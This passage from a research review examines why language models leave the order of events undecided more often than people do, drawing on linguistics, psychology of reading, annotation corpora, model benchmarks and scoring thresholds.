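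People judged the same pairs as the models, so strange pairs could create a gap only if they gave the models more trouble than they gave people, as overlapping states might. A bigger concern is that the researchers don't describe how they chose pairs for the forms. Suppose a model had left 15% of all its pairs undecided, and the researchers had picked equal numbers of pairs it had labelled "before", "after", "while" and "none" for variety. The model's abstention rate on the form would then be 25%, with no change in its behaviour. Nothing suggests that they did this, and a random draw would avoid the problem, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

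### How much of the gap is left

The published results don't show whether either model ever chose "none", so every abstention could be a contradiction, and scoring could explain the whole gap. But GPT-4o mini probably did choose "none" at least some of the time. It apparently left 6 of its 12 COPA pairs undecided. If it contradicted itself 17% of the time, as it did after considering the flipped question, the chance of six or more contradictions would be about 1%. At the 31% rate for separate questions, it would be about 13%. These rates come from yes-or-no questions and may not carry over to a choice of four labels.

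A rough calculation for COPA suggests how much of the gap might remain without the effect of scoring. If contradictions account for 17 percentage points of the models' combined rate, the models chose "none" on about 18% of pairs. If individual workers abstained 8% of the time, the gap shrinks from 35 points to 10. Both inputs are guesses, and the wording and choice of pairs could move the result either way. But it is quite possible that most of the published gap comes from scoring and that the models are still somewhat more hesitant than people.

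Scoring explains the rest of the disagreement less well. The two-order rule only removes answers, so it can't have produced the conflicts in which a model and people both gave definite answers. Majority voting might have exaggerated those conflicts where opinion was divided, but the models still chose an order that most people rejected.

De Santis and colleagues inspected the undecided pairs, but their inspection doesn't show how many were real abstentions, because a pair would look the same in the results whether the model answered "none" twice or contradicted itself.

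The raw labels for each order would settle this. "None" both times is an ordinary abstention, and "none" once suggests wavering. "Before" both times points to a bias towards whichever event is listed first, while "before" one way and "while" the other suggests that the events overlap. Individual human votes would show how often one person abstains, which is a fairer comparison for one model. If the forms contained 53 pairs, as the percentages suggest, the full record would be 106 model labels and about 1,300 human votes.

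Anyone who still has access to the two models could use the published code to produce new labels, but not the votes. A new experiment could give models and people the same wording. It could also ask some people about each pair in both orders, a few minutes apart, to measure how often they contradict themselves.

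## How readers infer unstated order, and when they decline to

On the Milan forms, "no clear relation" was the majority answer for 6.7% of the SocialIQA pairs and none of the COPA pairs. The models may look hesitant by comparison only because people readily infer an order, either in general or when asked for one on a form.

In *Learning Sentence-internal Temporal Relations*, Lapata and Lascarides (2006) use a three-sentence story to show how much unstated order readers can infer. John kisses a girl he met at a party, leaves the party and walks home, and remembers talking to her and asking her name. The story contains no "before", "after" or "while". Native speakers still infer that John met the girl before he kissed her and talked to her before he left, although the conversation comes last in the text. Lapata and Lascarides list the cues as clause order, tense and aspect, relations between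 word meanings, and world knowledge.

### Order of mention and "and then"

Readers assume that a writer tells events in the order they happened, unless something suggests otherwise. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people expect each other to follow certain maxims in conversation. One of them, the maxim of manner, includes being orderly, so the event a speaker mentions first probably happened first.

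This assumption explains why "and" often seems to mean "and then". In an example from Wilson and Sperber's *Pragmatics and Time*, someone says "I took out my key and opened the door", and hearers assume the key came out first. They infer the same order from "I took out my key. I opened the door." That version has no "and", so the order can't come from the word's meaning and is instead an implicature. The linguist Robyn Carston noticed that it sounds odd to say that Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth, because it suggests she brushed them in bed. Noveck and Chevaux found that older children and adults read "and" as "and then" more often than younger children do.

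A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (Pandia, Cong and Ettinger, 2021) uses test sentences built on this principle. One begins "Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers." Most people would assume that the paperwork came first, but the speaker can go on, "in fact, Maggie did the paperwork by hand after the company bought new computers." This continuation is surprising but consistent. It would be a contradiction if the speaker had said "and then" instead of "and". The speaker can also reinforce the implicature by adding "which is to say, before the company bought new computers", which would be redundant after "and then".

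The original sentence about Maggie is therefore true whichever event came first. Readers can understand its English correctly and still give different answers. They should answer "none" if they count only what the sentence states, and "before" if they assume the speaker described the events in order.

How reliably order of mention indicates event order depends on the kind of text. *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), the source of the coffee-shop and Boston examples, tested the rule that whatever comes later in a news article happened later. The rule was right for 30% of pairs. "Before" and "after" each cover about 30% of the pairs in the corpus, so the rule would have scored about 60% if the articles had told everything in order. It got about half of the ordered pairs right, which is no better than chance. This may be because news reports tend to open with the latest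 development and fill in the background afterwards.

### Tense, aspect and familiar sequences

Tense can override the order of mention. "He had already read the book" places the reading before the point the story has reached, wherever the sentence appears. Aspect has a similar effect, since readers usually take ongoing activities and states to have begun earlier.

Lascarides and Asher (1991), in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, illustrate this with "Max opened the door. The room was pitch dark." Readers assume that the room was already dark when Max opened the door. Lascarides and Asher trace this to another of Grice's maxims, relevance. The writer would have mentioned when the darkness began if that mattered, so it presumably began before the story did. But in "Max switched off the light. The room was pitch dark", the room becomes dark after Max acts. The two examples have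 the same grammar, so readers can tell them apart only by knowing what light switches do.

Much of this knowledge comes in familiar sequences of events, which psychologists call scripts. Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky (2019) describe scripts as mental representations of stereotypical activities in the first version of *NarrativeTime*. If a story says that John wakes up, brushes his teeth, gets dressed, goes to the office and proposes to Mary, a reader will probably remember two events, the morning routine and the proposal. The routine hardly needs words such as "then" because readers already know roughly how a morning goes.

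Scripts help less with events that last a while, because writers seldom say when such events start and stop. Coll-Florit and Gennari, whose work Ning and colleagues cite, found that readers take longer to process lasting situations, such as owing 50 bucks, than momentary ones, such as losing 50 bucks.

### "Max fell. John pushed him."

Sometimes these cues conflict. In "Max stood up. John greeted him", readers put the greeting second. In "Max fell. John pushed him", they put the push first. Lascarides and Asher explain the difference with rules that hold "unless there is information to the contrary". Call the event in the first sentence *e*₁ and the event in the second *e*₂. Four rules matter to begin with:

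- **Narration:** if two clauses are connected, the second normally continues the story from the first.
- If the second clause continues the story, *e*₁ comes before *e*₂. This rule has no exceptions.
- **The causal law:** if two connected clauses describe a person falling and someone pushing that person, the push normally caused the fall.
- An effect never comes before its cause. This rule has no exceptions either.

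Only Narration applies to the greeting, so Max stands up before the greeting. Both Narration and the causal law apply to the fall, but they conflict. Narration would put the fall before the push, while the causal law makes the fall an effect of the push.

Lascarides and Asher resolve the conflict with what they call the Penguin Principle, under which the more specific of two conflicting default rules applies. For example, birds normally fly but penguins normally don't, so anyone who learns that Tweety is a penguin should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. The causal law likewise takes precedence over Narration, because it covers only clauses about falling and pushing, while Narration covers any connected clauses.

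Another default is that if *e*₂ caused *e*₁, the second sentence normally explains the first, a relation that Lascarides and Asher call Explanation. This default also conflicts with Narration and overrides it for the same reason. The logic shows only that the fall did not come before the push, so the two could have coincided.

Readers can still revise any of these inferences. If the next sentence said that Max rolled off the poolside into the water, many would probably go back to putting the push second.

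The same logic also describes when to draw no conclusion. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, and neither rule is more specific than the other, so we can't infer whether Nixon was a pacifist. Similarly, if a reader had two equally specific clues supporting opposite orders of events, "can't tell" would be the right answer.

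A lack of clues would not be enough to make readers leave the order undecided, because Narration supplies an order whenever two clauses are connected and nothing blocks it. If people read this way, they should hardly ever abstain on neighbouring events in a short story, and readers in Milan hardly ever did. But two events at opposite ends of a long news article may have no default order, because Lascarides and Asher allow a new sentence to connect only to certain earlier ones.

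### How much readers infer unprompted

These rules describe what a reader could conclude, but psychologists disagree about how much of this work readers do when nobody asks them to.

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Inference During Reading*, proposed the minimalist view that readers automatically make only two kinds of inference: those that rest on easily available information, and those needed to make sense of neighbouring statements. Readers make more elaborate inferences only when they have a particular purpose, on this view. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, defended a constructionist view, in which readers search for meaning and try to build a coherent picture of the whole situation. According to Vanderbilt University's *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), such readers keep trying to answer "why" questions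 and therefore infer the causes of events and the larger goals behind people's actions.

Both sides could cite experiments. *What is minimal about predictive inferences?* (McDaniel, Schmalhofer and Keefe, 2001) describes a typical result that supports the minimalists. Readers are quicker to pronounce a word related to a predictable event if the word appears right after the sentence that suggests the event, but the advantage is gone after one more sentence. Readers seem to anticipate the event without developing the inference much.

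Constructionists could cite Long, Golding and Graesser, who reported that readers of stories spontaneously infer the goals behind characters' actions. But *Superordinate Goal Inferences* notes that this evidence came from tests with a long delay between the sentence and the probe. Minimalists could reply that the delay gave readers time for deliberate effort, a complaint they have also made about much of the other evidence for rich inference.

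Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference During Reading*, countered that minimalism had serious shortcomings, starting with its definition. *Minimalism versus constructionism* calls the choice between the two views a false dichotomy, because connecting two neighbouring sentences often requires a model of the situation.

*Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, reviews experiments that suggest familiarity and purpose matter more than the type of inference. Participants read a text about spray cans, which said that chlorine compounds work well as propellants "because they react with almost no other substance". The "because" makes sense only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Some participants had just read a sentence stating this, and others had to work it out.

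Inferring the missing premise should have taken extra time, but the two groups' reading times did not differ reliably (3.8 and 3.9 seconds). When participants later had to judge whether the premise was true, those who hadn't read it took 0.3 seconds longer, apparently because they were only then making the inference. In a follow-up, the text stated the opposite, that propellants *must* combine with the product. Of the participants asked to improve the text, 76% missed the contradiction. Even among those who knew there might be one, 45% missed it.

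The result changed when participants had a reason to care. When they knew beforehand that they would have to answer "How do spray cans work?", they spent 0.7 seconds longer on the "because" sentence if the premise was missing. Background knowledge also helped, since experts in economics made causal inferences about economics as they read, even without the word "because", while non-experts did not.

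The Milan forms met both conditions. The texts were about everyday life, and asking which event came first gave readers a purpose, much as the question about spray cans did. The low human abstention rate therefore shows that people can infer an order when asked, but not that they would have done so unprompted.

### How often annotators decline

People leave the order of events undecided far more often when the instructions present that as a normal answer. Three groups of researchers have labelled event order in the same 36 news articles under different rules.

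| Corpus | Pairs covered | Labelled vague |
|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | All pairs in the same or neighbouring sentences | 46% |
| MATRES | Pairs of verbs on the main time axis | 19% |
| NarrativeTime | All pairs in the article | About 15% |

The articles did not change, so the difference must come from which pairs each group included and what they asked about them.

Cassidy and colleagues set an 80% confidence rule for TimeBank-Dense, so an annotator who was only 70% confident in "before" should answer "vague". Their software also required annotators to label every pair. Annotators had to answer "vague" when a pair combined a general statement, such as that lions eat meat, with a specific event nearby.

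In the published comparison of the two main annotators, one chose "vague" for 31% of some 9,300 pairs and the other for 21%, but they agreed on it for only 13%. Counting disagreements as "vague" too brings the figure for these pairs to 48%. So disagreement accounts for most of the 46% that Cassidy and colleagues call the first count of how many relations in news are "truly vague".

Still, 21% and 31% are individual rates, and they are much closer to the Milan models' 33% to 35% than to the Milan crowd's 0% to 7%. People can therefore be about as hesitant as the models. But these annotators were researchers following a strict rule on difficult texts, so their rates don't show how ordinary readers behave.

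MATRES, the corpus by Ning and colleagues, has fewer vague pairs partly because it leaves out many of the doubtful ones. The scheme keeps hypotheses, general statements and negated events off the main axis, along with intentions and opinions, which have their own axes. Crowd workers excluded 28% of the events from the main axis. Only about 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 pairs of verb events in TimeBank-Dense remain in MATRES, including those on the intention and opinion axes.

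Asking only which event started first removed more doubt. Of the 800 shared pairs labeled vague in TimeBank-Dense, 608 have a definite relation in MATRES, which compares only starting points. In one of these pairs, it "became clear" that controllers could not contact a plane, and someone said a prayer. It is hard to say when that realization was complete, but it presumably began before the prayer.

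MATRES also labels 120 pairs vague that have a definite order in TimeBank-Dense, out of 312 vague pairs in all. Ning and colleagues suspect that annotators often give a vague pair an order "due to lack of thinking". They introduced their two questions, whether each event could have started first, to make people consider both possibilities. If they are right, people sometimes decide on an order because they haven't considered the alternative.

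NarrativeTime lets annotators record what they know and leave the rest open. They place events on a timeline instead of judging pairs one at a time. If Mary finds John working, the annotator ties his work to the moment she finds him and marks its start and end as unknown. If she calls for him and he stops, only the start is unknown. Groups of events that can't go on the main timeline go on a side branch, attached before or after some point. Annotators also place events that may not have happened on the timeline and mark doubt or denial separately, so the sending of a birthday present has a position even if John never sent it.

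The result is 102,313 relations, compared with 12,715 in TimeBank-Dense. Only events on different branches count as vague by default, and the annotators could still say a good deal about those. The two annotators had written the guidelines together, but one used "vague" more than twice as often as the other. When Rogers and colleagues examined six articles closely, they attributed only 8% of the disagreements to mistakes. The largest group, 30%, concerned whether a cluster of events happened in sequence or at roughly the same time.

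### Guessing a missing connective

Annotation can show that readers agree with each other without showing that they are right. Lapata and Lascarides tested whether readers were right by taking 40 sentences from a news corpus and deleting a connective, such as "before" or "while", from each. They asked 198 native speakers of English to choose the missing word from eight: "after", "as", "before", "once", "since", "until", "when" and "while". The original word served as the answer because the writer had used it to state the relation.

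On average, the volunteers chose the original word 46.9% of the time (kappa 0.42), compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Two volunteers agreed with each other 45.0% of the time (kappa 0.41).

Some of these errors hardly matter, because "when" and "after" are often interchangeable. Outright reversals were uncommon. Volunteers chose "before" 3% of the time when the writer had put "after", and "after" 5% of the time when the writer had put "before". The second figure rises to 16%, however, if "once" and "since" count as versions of "after".

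Overlapping events gave the volunteers more trouble. In one sentence, Polish strikers shut Gdansk's port ___ Warsaw rushed riot police to the city. The missing word was "as", but "before", "after" and "when" also fit, and the choice changes who seems to be responding to whom. Across all the "as" sentences, volunteers chose the right word only 33% of the time. In sentences with "while", 16% of the answers were "after", which turns an overlap into a sequence.

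The volunteers saw each sentence without the rest of the article and had no "can't tell" option, so they had to guess where a careful reader might have abstained. Their answers could still be checked against a correct one. The Milan crowd's answers can't be checked this way, because nobody asked the writers of those texts what order they had in mind.

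## Whether models can infer unstated order

A model that can't work out which of two events came first has good reason to answer "no clear relation". One way to test whether this explains the Milan abstentions is to remove that answer, as Lapata and Lascarides did with their volunteers. A model that does well when it has to choose can use the cues, but if it does no better than guessing, it would have been right to abstain.

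Nobody seems to have done this with the Milan pairs, so the evidence comes from other texts and mostly from other models.

### A forced choice in 360 stories

Sakhawat and colleagues ran the most thorough test. When a passage doesn't state a relation, their prompt tells the model to "choose the most plausible one". They wrote the 360 passages themselves, and most are personal stories set in Bangladesh. The typical passage has 241 words and 17 events. Only 22 mention a year or a day of the month, so the models had to rely on phrases like "twelve days later", tense, and general knowledge.

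The event lists mostly follow the order in which things happened, so "before" is the right answer for 61% of the pairs. To show any skill, a model has to do better than a program that always answers "before".

| Model | Right, on pairs it answered | Always "before", on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 58.5% | 62.4% |
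| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 61.2% |

The fifth model, Mistral-Nemo, gave usable answers for only 2% of pairs. Each model answered a different set of pairs, but the top models rank in the same order on the 22,665 pairs that the other four models all answered. On those pairs, DeepSeek scored 80.5% and GPT-6-Luna 78.6%, while always answering "before" scored 61.5%.

These scores understate how well the models can tell before from after, because an answer counts as correct only if it picks the right one of 13 relations. Judging from a breakdown of the before-and-after pairs, DeepSeek got about 88% of them right, while always answering "before" would get about 78%. The experiment cost less than $9 in model fees, so more expensive models might well do better.

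We can't say how people would have scored on these passages, because Sakhawat and colleagues did not measure how well human annotators agree on them. Their answer key also has some mistakes. In 32 passages, for example, it marks A as ending exactly when B starts, B as ending exactly when C starts, and A as ending exactly when C starts, which is impossible. DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna also agreed with each other (kappa 0.65) more than either agreed with the key (0.58 and 0.52). The two models may share a bias, or the key may have more mistakes than its authors know.

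### Why so many cells were blank

Blanks made up 40% of all pairs for DeepSeek. Most came from rows with the wrong number of symbols, which the main scoring rule discarded, so they are not evidence of caution. The grids were large, with 6,084 cells for a story of 78 events. About 18% of DeepSeek's rows had the wrong length, and more than three quarters of those were off by one symbol.

The more lenient scoring program reads each faulty row twice, aligning the symbols first from the left and then from the right, and keeps the symbols that match. If an event comes before ten others and the model writes "before" eleven times, the two readings match and the program keeps all ten symbols. The program then fills the remaining gaps from the model's answer to the same pair in the opposite order. This raised DeepSeek's coverage to 84% and GPT-6-Luna's from 48% to 87%.

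DeepSeek's recovered answers were slightly more accurate than the rest, at 76.7% right, which suggests it had not been skipping pairs because it was unsure about them. GPT-6-Luna's recovered answers were worse than its others (61.0% against 72.8%), but nearly all of its blanks were in longer passages, where it made more mistakes anyway. On passages with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini each answered at least 97% of pairs. On passages with more than 40 events, DeepSeek answered 34% and GPT-6-Luna 10%.

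### Flashbacks and overlaps

DeepSeek's mistakes were concentrated in flashbacks where the list of events also put the later event first. It got 74% of those before-and-after pairs right, and GPT-6-Luna got 71%. When the story and the list both followed the order in which things happened, DeepSeek got 91% right, and it did just as well when only one of them was reversed. When the story told a pair in reverse, about three quarters of both models' mistakes came from putting the events in the order they were told.

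Still, 74% is a good score for flashback pairs. A program that assumed events happened in the order mentioned would get every one wrong, so DeepSeek must usually have used a tense, a connective or something about the events themselves. Under the 80% rule that Cassidy and colleagues gave their annotators, DeepSeek should answer ordinary pairs and leave flashbacks undecided, if it can tell which pairs are flashbacks. Gemini got only 23% of the flashback pairs right and would have done better to abstain.

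Models did worse on overlaps. Sakhawat and colleagues score each relation from 0 to 1, combining how many true cases a model finds with how often it is right when it names that relation. No model scored above 0.07 on partial overlaps, where one event starts first and the other ends last. When the first event overlapped the second, DeepSeek labelled 24% of the pairs "before", as if the first had ended before the second began. Overlaps make up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the estimate is rough. People also have trouble with overlaps. Lapata and Lascarides's volunteers restored a missing "as" only a third of the time. The Milan labels are also less strict, because "while" covers both partial overlap and one event falling inside another.

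De Santis and colleagues thought that chaining, or inferring that A came before C because A came before B and B came before C, could have settled some of their undecided pairs. Sakhawat and colleagues found that a failure to chain rarely explained their models' errors. When DeepSeek got a pair from distant sentences wrong, it had the two links needed to work out the answer only 4% of the time, compared with 78% for pairs it got right. The models mostly went wrong earlier, by misplacing an event and then getting many of its relations wrong. In passages where DeepSeek made at least five errors, a single event was involved in an average of 31% of them.

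### Events that the text only implies

*LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gave a forced-choice test to language models including Mistral Large 2, one of the two Milan models. The researchers collected 512 yes-or-no questions about the order of events in US federal complaints, mostly disputes between workers and employers. In 210 of the questions, one of the two events is implicit, meaning the text never mentions it. A complaint may report that two companies entered a settlement agreement, and a reader can infer that they negotiated first. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models 512 questions from Tracie, an older collection about implicit events in short stories.

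These are the scores when the prompt included three solved examples. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Legal texts, all pairs | Legal texts, one implicit event | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 79.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.2% | 80.8% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 68.7% | 66.2% |

Most of the models scored about the same whether or not an event was implicit. With about 200 questions, gaps of one to three percentage points could easily be chance. Barale and colleagues suggest that implicit events may even be easier to place, because they are usually close to the stated event that implies them.

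Every model in the table scored lower on the short stories than on the legal texts, which mention dates about ten times as often and have longer paragraphs that give more context. The short stories are much more like the Milan texts, so Mistral Large 2's 64.6% on the short stories is probably a better guide to how it would do on a story about a barbecue than its 73.9% on the legal texts.

Even that figure depends on the prompt. When the solved examples also showed step-by-step reasoning, Mistral Large 2 rose to 72.4% on the stories but fell to the same figure on the legal texts. With one such example instead of three, it got 58.4% on the stories.

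Mistral Large 2 helped to write the legal questions in *LexTime*, and 23% of its draft items needed correcting by hand. The researchers resolved ambiguous cases while labelling, so every question has a definite answer, and the test can't show whether models can tell when there is no definite order. No one measured how well people do on it.

Older models sometimes favoured one answer. Kishore and He (2024), in *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data*, found that GPT-3.5 answered "after" for 53% of the Tracie pairs, although that answer was correct for only 42%. GPT-4 leaned towards "before" when the text mentioned both events. When asked to choose between "before" and "after", GPT-4 called the order indeterminable for only about 2% of Tracie pairs. But when it judged "A before B" and "A after B" separately as true or false, it rejected both for about 60% of pairs. The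 same model could therefore look decisive or very hesitant about the same stories, depending on how the question was asked. Later models may not have these exact preferences.

### Finished and unfinished actions

Verb aspect is one of the main cues to whether events overlap. "Rob was washing the dishes" allows for another event during the washing, while "Rob washed the dishes" presents the job as done. The difference matters most for actions with a natural end point. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that anyone who was running has run, but someone who was building a house may never have built one.

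*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use this cue. It uses 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments on people, each in two versions that differ only in the aspect of one verb. Seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, judged whether a statement was true of the story. They could also answer "both" or "can't decide", and each prompt had 30 variants. The human figures come from an earlier study.

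| Story | Statement | Expected answer | Models gave it | People gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

Models matched people on finished actions but did far worse on unfinished ones. Showing them only the sentence, without the story, did not fix this.

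The expected answers are debatable, because Lena could still have arrived after a story that ends with her running. "Can't decide" would be a reasonable response, though it counts as wrong in the scoring. But the models chose something other than true or false in only 9% of their answers. Even if all of those were about unfinished actions, they would make up only 18% of the answers there, while 65% and 82% missed the expected answer. Most of the time, then, the models treated an unfinished action as finished. They committed themselves too readily, the opposite of what the models in Milan seem to have done.

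A second experiment tested inferences about causes. In one story, Alisha waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase while Rob deals with the dishes, and a few sentences later there is a loud noise. People attributed the noise to the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them than if he "washed" them, since in the first case he may still be washing them when the noise occurs. The models shifted in the same direction, but most of them chose the dishes less often than people did. The larger models came closer to people's rate when Rob "was washing" the dishes. When he "washed" them, about a third of people still chose the dishes, and every model's rate was much lower.

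The models detected the cue but used it less than people did when explaining a later event. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely on typical patterns, and stories usually report actions as complete. This reliance would also help explain DeepSeek's trouble with overlaps, since a model that treats an ongoing action as finished will tend to answer "before" when the right answer is "while".

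De Santis and colleagues found a related weakness in early trials of their program. Various models were only about 65% accurate at identifying whether a text presented something as having really happened. If a model can't tell whether the text presents Cameron's barbecue as having happened, that is another reason it might leave the timing undecided.

### Relative dates and missing dates

Models have matched or beaten people at sorting events by date. In *Time Tells* (2025), by Sun, Tong and colleagues, six models and three annotators put events from Wikipedia-style biographies in order. The annotators worked in information science, and one co-wrote the study. Thirty passages gave full dates or years. In the other 70, phrases such as "eight years later" or "the end of the 47th Olympics" replaced some dates.

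| | Whole order right, dates given | Whole order right, mixed expressions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 63% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 42% |
| Three annotators | 56% each | 30%, 34% and 42% |

When dates are given, the gap between the best models and the annotators is two passages out of 30. When the passages use mixed expressions, it is much larger. But the two conditions used different passages, so some of the annotators' drop may have come from harder texts, and three people are a small sample. The models may also have seen some of these biographies in training, although Sun and colleagues took steps to limit this. The weakest models did badly in both conditions, with GPT-3.5, for example, getting 13% and 16%.

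A follow-up from March 2026, *Human-LLM Divergence in Temporal Reasoning under Mixed Time Expressions*, reports the same scores on the same 100 passages, so it is a new interpretation of the result rather than a replication. It argues that models may be using shortcuts, because their answers matched the correct order more closely than they matched the annotators' answers. That could equally mean that the annotators made mistakes the models didn't. "Eight years later" is also an explicit cue, so success here shows that models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can infer an unstated order, such as guests arriving before a barbecue.

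Another result in *Time Tells* seems to show the opposite. When the researchers hid a single year in passages that otherwise gave dates, GPT-4 got the whole order right in only 3% of them, and DeepSeek-Reasoner got it right in none. Sun and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on explicit dates.

This result is hard to believe. Each question had four sentences, and three of them normally kept their dates. A model that sorted those three and placed the fourth at random would get the whole order right 25% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffling all four. Hiding one year shouldn't stop a model from reading the others, so something else probably went wrong, perhaps in the prompt or the scoring. For instance, the prompt's worked example had the answer "1,2,3,4", and a model that copied it would score at about chance. The stories by Sakhawat and colleagues also count against the conclusion,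 because DeepSeek did no better on pairs where both sentences contained a calendar expression (72.0%) than on pairs where neither did (74.8%).

### Declining to answer despite a preference

The clearest sign that models may abstain on questions they could answer comes from a study of how long events feel. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) wrote pairs of short scenes based on known illusions about time. In one pair, Emily spends one evening polishing silver and ironing tablecloths, and another lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. Both evenings last equally long, and the question is which felt longer to her. Psychologists would expect it to be the evening she spent watching the fan.

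Sixty people and 14 models judged 250 such pairs, which covered five illusions from both the character's and the reader's point of view. People showed the expected effect in seven of the ten combinations. Models showed the same effect in all seven, and on average they picked the expected scene 17 percentage points more often than people did. For scenes like Emily's, models picked it 84% of the time and people 70%. The task tests felt length rather than order, but it shows that models draw conclusions about time that aren't stated in the text.

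Bao and Srikumar then let the models also answer "same" or "cannot tell". OpenAI's gpt-oss models avoided choosing most often, answering "same" up to 85% of the time in some conditions. Alibaba's Qwen models avoided choosing about 10% of the time, usually with "cannot tell", and Google's Gemma models hardly ever did. When gpt-oss-20b had to pick a scene, it chose the one that should feel longer to the character about 74% of the time, whichever scene came first. So it often had a preference that it didn't express when it could avoid choosing.

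"Same" is a defensible answer because the question states that both events lasted equally long. The experiment also didn't give people these two options, so it can't show whether gpt-oss declined more than people would. Gemma 3 27B's results show that a low abstention rate doesn't prove ability. It nearly always answered, but its answer depended heavily on the order of the options. It picked the scene that should feel longer 96% of the time when that scene was listed first and 46% of the time when it was listed second.

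### Could inability explain the Milan result?

An inability to infer the order could explain how often the two models in Milan left it undecided. A model that can infer the answers to a share *k* of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Mistral Large 2's score of 64.6% on short stories would mean that it could infer 29% of the answers, and its 72.4% with step-by-step reasoning would mean 45%. If it abstained whenever it would otherwise have guessed, it would leave more than half of the questions undecided. GPT-4o mini got 78.8% of Kim and Hwang's single questions right, so by the same reasoning it would abstain on 42%. These shares are higher than the two models' combined rates in Milan, which were 33% and 35%.

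This calculation is crude. Models often have a partial idea of an answer, and the Tracie questions may be harder than the Milan ones, since they involve events that the story never mentions and sometimes ask when an event ended. But it shows that inability could explain the Milan abstention rates. On COPA, Mistral Large 2 also contradicted people about twice as often as it abstained, which looks more like weak ability than excessive caution.

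The argument is much weaker for a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which got about 88% of before-and-after pairs right in longer and more complicated stories. If it left a third of the Milan pairs undecided, it would almost certainly be abstaining on some that it could order. Abstaining on flashbacks and overlaps would be more justified, but only if the model was less confident about the pairs it was likely to get wrong. Forced choices can't test this because they record only the model's answer. Researchers have to estimate its confidence another way, such as by asking the same question many times.

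## What sets a model's threshold for abstaining

A model can lean towards "before" and still answer "none". The third explanation is that this happened in Milan, where the models had a usable guess about the order but needed more confidence than people did to give it.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts *c* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining when *p* is above a threshold of *c*/(1 + *c*).

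Suppose a model is 70% confident in "before". If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (*c* = 1), the threshold is 50%. Answering gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points (*c* = 3), the threshold is 75%. Answering now loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 − 0.9), so the model should choose "none", even though its reading of the text is the same.

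With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess never does worse than abstaining. People filling in the Milan forms were roughly in this position, since De Santis and colleagues mention no penalty for a wrong answer about timing. The 80% rule for TimeBank-Dense annotators corresponds to *c* = 4, which suits someone who thinks a wrong label does four times as much harm as a right one does good. This may partly explain why those annotators left so many more pairs undecided than the Milan crowd.

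Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the same calculation in reverse. To make a threshold of *t* worthwhile, a test should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is 3 points at 75% and 9 at 90%. (They print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want tests to state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions. Without these, a model's threshold can only come from its training and the wording of the prompt.

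### Two models with the same abstention rate

An abstention rate reflects both sensitivity and the criterion, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell the cases that warrant a response from those that don't, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before responding.

Imagine 100 pairs of events. A careful reader could infer the order of 80 of them, and the other 20 are open.

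| | Chose an order, 80 orderable pairs | Chose an order, 20 open pairs | Abstained, all 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 1 | 34 |
| Model B | 56 | 10 | 34 |

*H* is the share of orderable pairs for which a model chooses an order, and *F* is the share of open pairs for which it does. Sensitivity (*d*′) is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Here *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A positive criterion means the model leans toward abstaining.

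Model A has a sensitivity of 2.5 and a criterion of +0.4. It can tell open pairs from orderable ones but is reluctant to commit. Model B has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a criterion of −0.3. It is rather too willing to commit and can hardly tell the two kinds of pair apart. Encouraging Model A to answer more would help, while Model B would mostly start inventing orders for the open pairs. (These figures leave aside whether the chosen order is correct.)

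*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem. On a test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally accurate, at 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions.

Neither quantity can be calculated for the COPA texts in the Milan experiment. A majority of people didn't choose "no clear relation" for any pair there, so by that standard no pairs were open and *F* is undefined. SocialIQA apparently had two open pairs, too few to be useful.

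### Calibration

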